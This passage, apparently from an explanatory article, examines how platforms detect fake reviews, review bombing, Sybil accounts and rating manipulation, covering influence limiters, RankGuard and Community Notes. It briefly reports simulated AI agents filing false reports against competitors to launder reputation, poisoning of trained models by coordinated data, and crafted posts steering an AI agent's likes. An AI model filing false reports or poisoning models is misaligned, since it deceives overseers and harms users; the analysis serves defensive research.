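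In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) have since shown that outsiders can find much of this activity from public data. Their method found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts it found, 87 were for products that sellers had advertised in the Facebook groups. They estimate that about one in eight verified five-star reviews in a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews lies within a recruitment network. Some of those reviews may be honest, since recruits can also review products without being paid to.

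Language models have made the text of a review even less useful as evidence. Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked people to tell machine-written product reviews from real ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better. A seller can use a language model to write 300 reviews in different styles, but still needs 300 accounts to post them.

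### Spreading 300 reviews over 60 days

An attacker can avoid a burst by posting slowly. An attacker who spreads 300 fake reviews over 60 days adds five a day. Whether those five go unnoticed depends on how many reviews the item normally gets.

If honest reviewers act independently and at a steady rate, the number of reviews in a period typically varies by about the square root of its average. An item that averages 100 reviews a day will often get 90 or 110. The last two columns of the table show the extra reviews divided by this normal variation, and a result above about 3 would rarely occur by chance.

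| Normal reviews per day | Rate if all 300 arrive in one day | Rate if five arrive each day | Excess in one day ÷ normal variation | Excess over 60 days ÷ normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 times normal | 6 times normal | 5.0 | 39 |
| 10 | 31 times normal | 1.5 times normal | 1.6 | 12 |
| 100 | 4 times normal | 1.05 times normal | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Five extra reviews a day are still obvious for the least popular item. For the most popular one, a detector that checks single days will miss them, but one that compares the whole 60 days with an earlier period may detect the increase. But the operator could not conclude much from it, because a price cut or a holiday can easily raise sales by 5%.

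The attacker can also corrupt the baseline, because Fei and colleagues' average covers a product's whole life, including any fake reviews. If a seller buys five reviews a day from launch, those reviews raise the average and the detector finds no burst.

Posting fake reviews slowly can make them less effective for the seller. Suppose a product has 600 honest reviews averaging 3.5 stars. If 300 fake five-star reviews arrive at once, the average rises to 4.0. If they arrive over 60 days, while another 600 honest reviews also average 3.5, the overall average reaches only 3.8. Cao and colleagues note that people who buy fake activity often set deadlines and that attackers pay for the computers they use, so both have reasons to hurry.

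If a broker uses the same 300 accounts for several sellers, the products will still share reviewers even when the reviews are spread out, and He and colleagues' method detects this overlap. With the example settings, CopyCatch would also catch the group once it had served a fifth seller at five reviews a day, because that makes 35 a week. A broker can stay within those settings by retiring each account after four sellers, but each order of 300 reviews then uses up the equivalent of 75 accounts. The price of those accounts limits the broker just as it limits spammers under a cap.

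Cao and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one target without SynchroTrap detecting them, however carefully the attacker scheduled their actions. With one-hour windows over a week, their formula gives about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, far more than any attacker could own.

### When thousands of real customers protest

Steam has had to deal with bursts of sincere reviews from people who own the product. Players call it *review bombing* when many of them post negative reviews at once, often to protest something the publisher has done.

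Valve, the company that runs Steam, introduced a graph of each game's positive and negative reviews over time in September 2017. In March 2019 it began to exclude some bursts of reviews from the score. Software flags unusual review activity, and Valve's staff investigate the cause. If the staff decide that the complaints are "off-topic", meaning they have little to do with whether future buyers will enjoy the game, Valve leaves every review from that period out of the score. The reviews remain on the page, and users can change a setting to include them in the scores they see.

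Valve gave copy protection and changes to licence terms as examples of off-topic complaints, although it acknowledged that some players care about them. It also accepted that the rule excludes reviews from people who reviewed the game during that period for unrelated reasons.

The protest over Helldivers 2, an online shooter published by Sony, shows how hard it is to decide what is off-topic. In early May 2024, Sony announced that Steam players would have to link a PlayStation Network account. The network was unavailable in more than 100 countries and territories where Steam had sold the game. Players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews within days. Sony dropped the plan about three days after announcing it, and many players then changed their reviews to positive.

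The account requirement threatened to make the game unusable for people who had paid for it in countries without PlayStation Network. Future buyers there would certainly have wanted to know this, even if the requirement could be called a matter of licence terms. How quickly the reviews arrived was evidence of how many people the decision affected.

A burst detector would have flagged this protest at once. A lockstep detector might not have, because the players had only one game in common and the CopyCatch example requires five shared targets. This difference helps distinguish a protest from a business that sells reviews, except when people protest against a publisher by reviewing its whole catalogue. In April 2019, for instance, players angry that Borderlands 3 would be released first on a rival store posted negative reviews of the earlier Borderlands games.

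### Coordination as a form of bargaining

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies what users can achieve by coordinating when a company trains a model on their data, as with workers on a freelancing platform. One worker has almost no influence on the model, but a group that agrees to change its data in the same way may have a lot. On this view, coordination gives users some bargaining power they would otherwise lack.

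In one strategy, members add an unusual signal to their data and pair it with a label they have chosen. The company's model learns to associate the two, and afterwards anyone who includes the signal is likely to receive that label. Let α be the group's share of the training data and ξ the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. If the company's model fits its data as well as possible, the strategy succeeds in at least this share of cases:

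1 − ξ · (1 − α) / α

This is the worst case, in which ordinary examples with the signal all have some other label. The model is trained on α examples that support the group for every (1 − α) · ξ that oppose it, so the group only needs to outnumber the people who already use the signal, rather than everyone else.

If the signal occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary examples, a group that supplies 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time, and one that supplies 1% succeeds at least 99% of the time. Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training a language model more than 2,000 times to classify skills in tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés. The results matched the theory closely, and groups that supplied less than 1% of the data could control the model's answers when their signal was present.

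A small share of reviewers has little effect on an average rating. If 1% of a product's reviewers change their rating from five stars to one, the average falls by only 0.04 stars. It took a very large number of Helldivers 2 players to change the game's score, but a much smaller group might change a trained model's response to a rare phrase.

The formula works equally well for a fraudster, and an operator cannot tell from the training data whether a group has a legitimate grievance. Some protesters also deliberately use false information. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reported in August 2026 on people who try to make future AI models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted data. Their opposition to AI may be sincere, but a company that uses their data still trains its model on false information. The Helldivers 2 players, by contrast,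 stated real complaints about a product they owned. An operator therefore has better grounds for judging feedback by whether it is true than for penalising people because they coordinated.

### Deleting, delaying or separating a burst

Suppose a game has 100,000 reviews, 90% of them positive, and receives 50,000 negative ones in three days. If the site counts them immediately, the score falls to 60%. If it deletes them, the score stays at 90% and later customers have no sign that anything happened.

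Deletion makes sense when the operator has evidence of fraud beyond timing, such as accounts that have repeatedly acted together. Even then, the operator can delete selectively. Facebook cancelled only the actions that an account shared with the rest of its group, to spare anything the real owner had done. Deleting purchased reviews late has limited use, because the seller keeps the sales that the higher rating brought in.

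Delay avoids this problem by keeping new reviews out of the score until the operator has checked them. SynchroTrap took up to 15 hours to combine a week's comparisons, so a site with similar technology might need to hold suspicious reviews for only a day or two. But honest customers would also have to wait for their reviews to count. If Steam had held the Helldivers 2 reviews for two weeks, the score would not have moved until long after Sony had given in. Valve considered a temporary lock on reviews in 2017 and rejected it, partly because it wanted to let players voice their opinions.

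Showing the burst separately lets readers judge it. In the example, the page could show 90% for the earlier reviews next to a notice that 50,000 people had posted negative reviews over three days, with the reason they gave. Yelp's public list of filtered reviews and Steam's graph both keep such evidence available. But many customers will see only the main score, so the operator still has to decide whether the burst counts towards it, as Valve does for games on which it earns a commission.

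Separate display is the safest of the three options for bursts from verified owners while the facts are in dispute, because the operator can reverse it without losing anyone's review. It works less well against the recruits whom He and colleagues studied, who also made real purchases. A notice about a sudden wave of five-star reviews might look like a recommendation. He and colleagues had seen the sellers' requests on Facebook, outside the site where the reviews appeared, so they could be confident that sellers had paid for reviews.

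## Recommender systems in which influence must be earned

Most operators can't watch sellers recruit reviewers the way He and colleagues did, so they have to judge an account by what it has done on their own site. Recommender systems can do this well because later events show whether a rating was useful. If a film service recommends a film to Ben because Ana liked it, and Ben then rates it, his rating shows whether hers helped.

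*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes a recommender system in which new accounts have almost no influence and gain more only by improving predictions. Each account's limit therefore depends on its record, unlike a contribution cap, which is the same for every account.

### How a rater gains and loses influence

The influence limiter works on top of an ordinary recommender, which predicts how likely a particular person, the *target*, is to like an item. Each rater has a reputation R, which starts close to zero. The limiter handles ratings one at a time, in the order they arrive.

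1. The recommender works out the prediction q that it would make if it took the new rating fully into account.
2. The limiter moves the current prediction p only part of the way towards q:

   new prediction = p + β · (q − p)

   Here β equals the rater's reputation R, up to a maximum of 1.
3. Once the target has rated the item, the limiter updates the reputation:

   new R = R + β · [(y − p)² − (y − q)²]

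   Here y is 1 if the target liked the item and 0 if not.

The part in square brackets is the error without the rating minus the error with it. It is positive if the rating helped and negative if it did harm.

Suppose Ana is new and has a reputation of 0.01. The service gives Ben a 50% chance of liking a film. Ana praises it. At full weight, her praise would raise the prediction to 90%, but the limiter raises it to only 50.4%. Ben likes the film, so Ana's reputation rises by 0.01 × (0.25 − 0.01) = 0.0024, to 0.0124.

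In the second round, the service again predicts 50% and Ana again praises the film. Her rating now moves the prediction slightly further, to 50.5%. This time Ben dislikes the film. Her reputation changes by 0.0124 × (0.25 − 0.81) = −0.0069, to 0.0055. She loses almost three times what she had gained, because squared error penalises a confident wrong prediction heavily.

Each success like the first one raises a rater's reputation by 24%, so a rater who starts with a reputation of 0.01 needs 22 in a row to reach full influence.

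Raters earn credit only for improving on the existing prediction. If trusted raters have already moved the prediction to 90%, a later rater who agrees with them doesn't change it and so earns no credit. This makes it hard to build a reputation by copying others. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), compare the rule to a prediction market, where a trader's profit depends on the price at the time of the trade. They also conclude that raters who want to maximize their influence do best by rating honestly.

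### The limit on damage

A rater loses reputation when its ratings make predictions worse, and reputation cannot fall below zero. The harm an account does therefore cannot exceed the good it has done plus its starting reputation. If an attacker has n accounts and each starts with c/n, their total net damage is at most c. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust.

Damage here means added squared error, so one unit can turn a perfect prediction into a completely wrong one. If 2,000 Sybil accounts start with 0.01 each, they can do at most 20 units of net damage. To reduce this to 0.2 units, the operator would have to start every account at 0.0001. An honest newcomer would then need 43 successes in a row to reach full influence, instead of 22.

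The guarantee covers net damage over all items, so an attacker who cares about only one item can still do it serious harm. Suppose an account has earned a reputation of 1 by rating films well, and then praises a bad film that its owner wants to sell. The prediction for that film rises from 50% to 90%, and the account's reputation falls to 0.44. A second false rating moves a prediction only from 50% to 68%. By the guarantee's measure, the account has still done more good than harm.

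The limit also applies separately to each target, or to each group of people who receive identical recommendations. A service that makes personal recommendations would have to track how useful Ana has been to Ben, to Carla and to everyone else. Pooling this evidence would let Ana earn influence sooner, but Resnick and Sami left how to do so safely to future work. They also counted only the immediate effect of a rating, though a false rating may distort later predictions in ways that an attacker who knows the recommender's algorithm can easily anticipate.

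### How much honest information the limit discards

A system could resist manipulation perfectly by ignoring all ratings, but its recommendations would be useless. Resnick and Sami therefore also measured how much information the limiter loses by restricting honest raters' influence at first. In 2007 they proved that the total loss from each rater, across all their ratings, is at most proportional to log(n/c). In 2008 they proved that, in the worst case, any (n, c)-robust system must discard an amount of information from each honest rater that also grows with log(n/c), so no other method can do fundamentally better.

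The proof relies on attackers who guess at random, some of whom will be right by luck. If 2,000 accounts each guess whether ten items are good or bad, about two of them will get all ten right. A system that trusted anyone with ten correct ratings would fully trust those two. To avoid this, the system has to wait longer before trusting anyone, so honest raters also wait longer to gain influence.

Because of the logarithm, protecting against many more accounts requires only somewhat more successes before a rater has full influence. In the film example, suppose the operator wants to keep net damage at 0.2 units against two million accounts instead of 2,000. The starting reputation falls by a factor of a thousand, but the number of successes needed for full influence rises only from 43 to 75. If the number of fake accounts has no limit, however, a robust system must discard everything that honest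 raters contribute.

People who rate only a few items lose the most influence. If accounts start at 0.0001, someone who rates 30 films with the same success as in Ana's first round finishes with a reputation of 0.06. If most of a site's users rate fewer films than that, the limiter will give their ratings little weight, however good their judgment is.

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) reduces this drawback by assuming that a few enthusiastic honest voters vote on a large share of the good items, as happens on many sites. The system then needs to find only a few of these people for each reader. It raises its trust in voters who were right about an item, but only when the voters it already trusts aren't providing enough help. This gives Sybil accounts fewer chances to gain trust by behaving well.

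DSybil's expected number of bad recommendations grows in proportion to D · log M, where D is the smallest number of honest users who have together voted for most of the good items, and M is the largest number of Sybil accounts that vote on any one item. Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg, a site that recommended news stories based on users' votes. They calculated that about 12% of DSybil's recommendations would be bad even if each story had ten billion fake votes and an average of only 1,239 honest ones. The figure fell to 6% for a reader who had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to 4% after a month.

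Yu and colleagues designed DSybil for items that are either good or bad, and for people who use a site often enough to build trust in others. It doesn't handle five-star ratings like Amazon's.

### Why newcomers start at the bottom

If an operator trusts newcomers until they do something wrong, anyone can cheat, abandon the account and return as a trusted newcomer. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem with a mathematical model of an online community.

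In their model, people meet in random pairs, and each person either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other person loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name, but changing one's name is free. In each period a fraction α of the people leave, and the same number of newcomers arrive.

If people could not change names, others could punish a cheat in the next period, and almost everyone would cooperate. When people can change names freely, the community can still sustain cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues", which means cooperating even though established members sometimes cheat them. A member who cheats and then changes names has to go through this again as a newcomer, so cheating is no longer worthwhile.

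A community could instead trust newcomers unless someone had misbehaved in the previous period. But in a large community, somebody makes a mistake or causes trouble in almost every period, so newcomers would almost always be distrusted. Friedman and Resnick proved that under these conditions, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than dues do.

The dues reduce the average payoff by a share of α / (2 − α), where α is the fraction of members who leave each period. The community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would give it if 10% of members leave each period, and about 14% if 25% leave. Each person loses roughly the same amount, a little over half the value of one period of cooperation, but people who stay briefly have less time to benefit from being established.

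Friedman and Resnick mention two ways that real communities collect dues from newcomers. Sellers on eBay wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear, and card traders expect the person without a reputation to post their card first. In both cases, the established member gains something from the newcomer's loss. But when a recommender ignores a newcomer's good ratings, nobody gains directly, and other users get worse recommendations.

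Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to treat newcomers better. The first is an entry fee, which makes it expensive to start again, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep poorer people out. The second is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. A trusted organisation checks who each person is and issues them one pseudonym for each community. It can use a cryptographic method called a blind signature to certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.

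Such identifiers would also help the influence limiter. If an attacker could obtain only 20 identities instead of 2,000, the operator could give every newcomer 100 times as much starting influence while keeping the same limit on the damage the attacker could do. But an organisation would have to verify everyone's identity, and people who distrust it might not take part.

### What 2,000 accounts cost

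Most large sites ask users for a phone number and send it a code, rather than checking who they are. Companies with large banks of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column below shows what the attacker in the spam example would pay at those prices for the 2,000 accounts needed to supply half the reports under a cap of five.

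| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification | Cost of 2,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $9,860 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $6,480 |
| United States | $0.26 | $520 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $200 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $160 |

These figures are averages across platforms and cover only verification. The attacker also has to run the accounts without the operator noticing that they belong together. Verification attempts can also fail. The Cambridge researchers succeeded in verifying fake American Facebook accounts in 21% of attempts with one large supplier and more than 90% with another. If the attacker pays for failed attempts, the American cost would rise to about $2,500 with the first supplier or $580 with the second.

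Much of the difference between the suppliers came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they can often be identified as business services, and many platforms block them. A number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. An operator that records the type of number can therefore make an attack more expensive.

Verifying an account by phone is expensive in Japan and Australia because of the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification. These high prices protect a site only if it requires local phone numbers, because an attacker can register a Facebook account in one country and use it to influence people in another. For Amazon, the global average price was $0.12 per account, so verifying the 300 accounts in the earlier example of fake reviews would cost $36.

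The cap in the spam example made the attacker buy 100 times as many accounts, but at American prices that raised the cost only from about $5 to $520. A spammer who expects to earn more than that from reaching people's inboxes would probably pay it.

Requiring older accounts adds little to this cost. The Cambridge index tracks new verifications, so it doesn't measure the price of accounts that are several years old. But an attacker who knows that accounts must be six months old, as Microsoft required for its Hotmail panel, can buy new ones and wait. The rule prevents an attacker from buying new accounts in response to an event and using them the same day, but an account's age is weak evidence that its owner is honest.

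A record of accuracy takes more work to build. If the influence limiter gives each account a starting reputation of 0.0001, bringing 2,000 accounts to full influence would take at least 86,000 ratings that each improve a prediction. Attackers can avoid this work by hijacking accounts that already have good records, or they can do the work and then use the accounts to cheat.

### Spending a good record

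In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this second possibility, which they call *reputation laundering*. They simulated AI agents that competed at tasks such as marketing products on social media and could report competitors for breaking the rules. If a report succeeded, the system removed the competitor, so some agents reported competitors that had done nothing wrong.

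Ye and Steinhardt's reputation score depends on how many of an agent's reports a separate model has judged valid (v) or false (f):

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. In the symmetric version, the penalty is f, so a false report counts as much as a valid one. An agent that files equal numbers of each keeps a score of about 0.5 indefinitely. If each false report counts three times as much, that agent's score settles at 0.25. In the escalating version, the first false report counts 3, the second 6, the third 9 and so on. If an agent keeps mixing valid and false reports, its score falls towards zero, whatever the proportions.

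From these rules it is possible to work out how many false reports an agent can file without ever dropping below its starting score:

| Weight of false reports | Maximum out of 100 reports | Maximum out of 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 33 | 333 |
| 3 each | 14 | 142 |
| 3, 6, 9, … | 5 | 17 |

A heavier fixed penalty makes laundering harder, but an attacker who files ten times as many reports in total can still include ten times as many false ones. With escalating penalties, the same tenfold increase allows only about three times as many false reports.

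Ye and Steinhardt made half the agents in the simulations bad, either by telling them to win at all costs or by training them on harmful examples from unrelated fields. The escalating rule separated good agents from bad ones better than the symmetric rule did in 10 of 12 settings, and it ranked first or second among five methods in 11 of the 12. But each simulation lasted only 15 rounds, so the evidence that the rule resists patient laundering comes mainly from the mathematics.

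The escalating score also falls towards zero for honest reporters if they make errors at a steady rate. Someone who is wrong 2% of the time has a score of 0.91 after 100 reports, 0.61 after 1,000 and 0.24 after 5,000, although their accuracy has not changed. The rule would eventually remove the influence of the prolific and reliable reporters whom Zheleva and colleagues found useful against spam. An operator could let old mistakes expire, but attackers would then get a new allowance of false reports each time theirs expired.

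The score counts all reports equally, so an attacker can build up a good score with easy, unimportant reports, then use it on one that matters. The influence limiter makes this harder because raters gain or lose reputation in proportion to how much their ratings change the prediction. Both methods need a reliable way to find out who was right. Ye and Steinhardt used a small language model to check reports, and noted that a sophisticated attacker could try to fool it.

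### Using one's own history as the test

When nobody can check a contribution directly, an operator may judge it by whether it resembles the others. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, use this method for *federated learning*, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and submit only the resulting changes. Participants start with a neutral reputation of 0.5, which has little effect in the early rounds. Their reputation rises slowly if a filter keeps accepting their changes and falls faster if the filter rejects them.

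Bouchiha and Blanc found that the reputations closely reflected how often the filter caught attackers and how often it wrongly rejected honest participants. A participant with unusual but genuine data can therefore lose reputation when the filter wrongly rejects it.

*Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) presents RankGuard, which avoids this by comparing each contribution with the recipient's own past behaviour. RankGuard is for search engines without a central server. Each user's computer trains its own model for ranking search results on the user's clicks and exchanges copies with other computers, some of which may send poisoned models.

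When a model arrives, RankGuard tests how well it would have predicted the user's clicks in past search sessions, compared with the user's current model. It gives less weight to clicks on results that were already near the top, since people tend to click those anyway. It then calculates

t = √N · (average improvement) / (standard deviation of the improvement)

where N is the number of past sessions. The new model receives a weight of

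α = 1 / (1 + e^(−4t))

and the user's current model receives the remaining 1 − α. Suppose a poisoned model is worse by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. After 25 sessions it receives a weight of 12%, and after 100 sessions a weight of 2%. An equally large improvement would receive 88% and then 98%.

RankGuard ignores the sender's age and reputation, so a useful model from a newcomer can get almost full weight immediately. An attacker gains nothing by buying an old account, and having a thousand accounts agree doesn't make a bad model fit the recipient's clicks any better. New recipients are the difficult case because they have few clicks to test models with. If the evidence is evenly balanced, t is 0 and the stranger's model receives half the weight.

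Gregoriadis and colleagues simulated a network of 100 users, 20 of them malicious, and measured the quality of the honest users' rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test, the malicious users trained their models by clicking on irrelevant results. Quality fell to 0.09 without a defence but was 0.40 with the RankGuard defence, compared with 0.33 for users who trained alone and 0.42 for a system in which the malicious users were already identified. RankGuard outperformed the other defences in most tests, but did poorly on one dataset when users clicked broadly and unpredictably. In that case, it scored 0.30 under the same attack, while the best alternative scored 0.43.

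The method depends on keeping the user's history private. When the researchers gave the attacker full access to it, the attacker could build harmful models that passed the test, and RankGuard's users ended up worse off than if they had trained alone. Testing each model on a random 20% of past sessions largely solved the problem, because the attacker no longer knew which sessions the test would use. An attacker may also be able to influence the history itself. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) showed that a series of crafted posts can gradually steer what an AI agent likes on social media.

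RankGuard needed about ten past sessions to reject a crude poisoned model and about 40 to reject a subtle one. Even the randomised version needed 80 to 150 sessions to become effective against the attacker who knew the user's history. Until then, new users were better protected if they accepted no models from strangers.

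## Community Notes: agreement between people who usually disagree

The influence limiter and RankGuard test each contribution against what a particular person liked. A political fact-check has no comparable test, because the readers who most need it may distrust whoever judges it to be true. X, formerly Twitter, lets its users judge fact-checks through Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone "if enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

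An early version of Birdwatch recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse this rule, and describes the method that replaced it. The new method looks for *bridging agreement*, meaning approval from people whose past ratings usually differ. It therefore measures source diversity by viewpoint as well as by account.

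### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that a rater *u* will give a note *n* as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is a constant for the whole system, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful.
- i_u, the rater term, is higher for lenient raters.
- i_n, the note term, is higher for notes that people approve of whatever their viewpoint.
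- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Each is a single positive or negative number, and their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side.

Nobody tells the algorithm what anyone's politics are. It estimates all these numbers from the record of who rated what, and people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar factors. It chooses the values that minimise

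Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 · (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 · (f_u² + f_n²)

The first part of the loss is the prediction error, and the rest penalizes large values. The penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on the factors, so the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can. The note term captures the approval that viewpoint and rater leniency don't explain.

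A note qualifies for display if its note term is above 0.4 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives these thresholds and tests the code that X published in June 2025. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The algorithm raises the threshold, or blocks the note, if unexpectedly many raters mark it as incorrect.

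### One hundred approvals against forty

Suppose μ is 0.17, the value that Truong and colleagues obtained from X's full data. Suppose also that every rater has a rater term of 0 and belongs to either side A, with a factor of +1, or side B, with a factor of −1. The algorithm then has to fit the remaining 1 − 0.17 = 0.83 of each "helpful" rating.

If 100 people on side A approve a note, the algorithm can account for the 0.83 with the note term, the note's factor or both. The penalty is smallest with a note term of 0.14 and a factor of 0.69, so the note fails both tests.

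If 20 people on each side approve the note instead, the factor can't explain their approval, because a positive factor would raise the prediction for side A but lower it for side B by the same amount. The model therefore attributes the approval to the note term, which comes to 0.83.

| Ratings | Note term | Note factor | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 approvals from side A | 0.14 | 0.69 | No |
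| 20 approvals from each side | 0.83 | 0 | Yes |
| 20 approvals from side A, 20 rejections from side B | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |

The real algorithm estimates the raters' values and the notes' values together, so actual scores would differ. But the example shows that a note needs support from both sides, and that either side can block it by rejecting it.

A blocked note normally keeps the status "needs more ratings" and is visible only to contributors. Under one rule that Community Notes (2025) added to its documentation, the stronger verdict "not helpful" requires at least three raters on each side, an average rating of 0.4 or less on each side, and a mean of those two averages of 0.3 or less.

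### Raters' records and the time allowed for rating

To join, people need an X account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules. New contributors start by rating other people's notes. They gain *rating impact* when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose it when they don't (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, 2025). They can write notes once they have a reliable record.

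A rater's record also determines whether their ratings count in full. The main model scores notes twice, and the second round includes only people who have made at least ten ratings and have a rater score of at least 0.66. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines the score as

rater score = (s − 10 · h) / t

Here t is the number of the person's valid ratings, s is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and h is the number of times they rated a clearly abusive note as helpful. Someone with 21 matches in 30 valid ratings has a score of 0.70 and qualifies. If they rate one such abusive note as helpful, their score falls to 0.37 and the second round ignores all their ratings.

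A rating counts toward this score only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the outcome was known. As with the influence limiter, nobody can build a record by copying a known outcome. But the score measures agreement with the eventual consensus, so a rater who is right when most people are wrong loses influence. X's separate models for particular topics don't use this filter because it would remove too many ratings.

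The timing rules give more people a chance to rate a note before and after it appears. Since March 2025, every qualifying note has waited 30 minutes before display. If a separate model predicts that the note will lose its "helpful" status, the wait can last up to three hours. According to the Community Notes documentation, X set this model to delay at most 60% of the notes that eventually keep that status. The algorithm updates a note's status for 14 days, then stops.

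### Accuracy and effect on spread

Studies of the notes that X displays have mostly been favourable. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were significantly less likely to reshare the posts they were attached to. Miller and colleagues cite three other studies. Matthew Allen and others examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. Isaac Slaughter and others found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and a team led by Yuwei Chuai found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62%.

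The accuracy figure comes from a subject with extensive medical evidence, and accuracy may be lower for breaking news. The 46% figure applies only after a note appears. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median lag of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. By then, most people who will see the post have already seen it.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that X attaches only about 10% of notes to posts.

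### How a minority can block notes

Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated data, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters as on X. Even when every rater was honest and unpolarised, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes. In a smaller test in which everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3%, so sparse ratings account for much of the problem.

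They then added bad raters, who rated most notes honestly but tried to reject the helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. Below that share, the filter on raters' records removed most of the bad raters, but above it, they influenced the consensus enough to make their own records look good.

Other bad raters targeted one side, rejecting only its helpful notes. When they made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm suppressed every helpful note from that side and continued to publish notes from the other. If raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from particular sides, bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes with as few as 5% of all raters.

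These percentages would mean a very large campaign on X. Truong and colleagues' data covered 1,153,498 raters, and 5% of that is nearly 58,000. Phone verification for that many accounts would cost about $15,000 at the average American price in the Cambridge index, and the attacker would also have to wait six months and build up the accounts' records. But the simulation spread the bad raters across all the notes. An attacker who wanted to block one note would need far fewer accounts, because all of them could rate that note.

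Columbia Journalism Review describes an attempt to change a note's status by recruiting real people to rate it. A note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy gained "helpful" status about three hours after its writer proposed it. The account that had posted the claim then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost that status. The Tow Center, which investigated the case, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but does not prove it.

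Notes often disappear after X displays them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 43,782 notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Display brought in more ratings, and raters became more favourable if they usually agreed with the note's writer and more hostile if they usually disagreed. Those who usually disagreed supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When the researchers reran the algorithm without their ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

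Chuai and colleagues attribute many of the disappearances to ideological or strategic rating. However, removing raters who mostly disapprove would tend to raise a note's score even if their criticism was fair. A note may also deserve to lose its status if its first few raters missed a mistake. The data predate March 2025, when X lengthened the waiting time to reduce such reversals.

Very active raters have a large influence even without coordinating. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed 184 million ratings from about 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. The most active tenth were also the most polarised. The researchers removed the most active raters from the data and reran X's algorithm.

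| Raters removed | "Helpful" notes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152,565 | |
| 10 | 147,978 | −3.0% |
| 1,000 | 144,503 | −5.3% |
| 10,000 | 137,535 | −9.9% |

Ten people out of 1.3 million therefore made a difference of 4,587 notes. This doesn't mean they manipulated the results, and removing any large batch of ratings would probably cause some notes to lose their status. The bridging formula requires support from different viewpoints, but it doesn't limit how many notes one person can help to decide. Nudo and colleagues suggest studying caps on individual activity or lower weights for hyperactive raters.

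### What it takes to fake both sides

If an attacker creates 2,000 accounts that all vote the same way, they will all be on one side, and the algorithm will attribute most of their support to viewpoint, as in the example of 100 approvals. To get a false note displayed, the attacker needs accounts on both sides, and an account's side depends on its past ratings.

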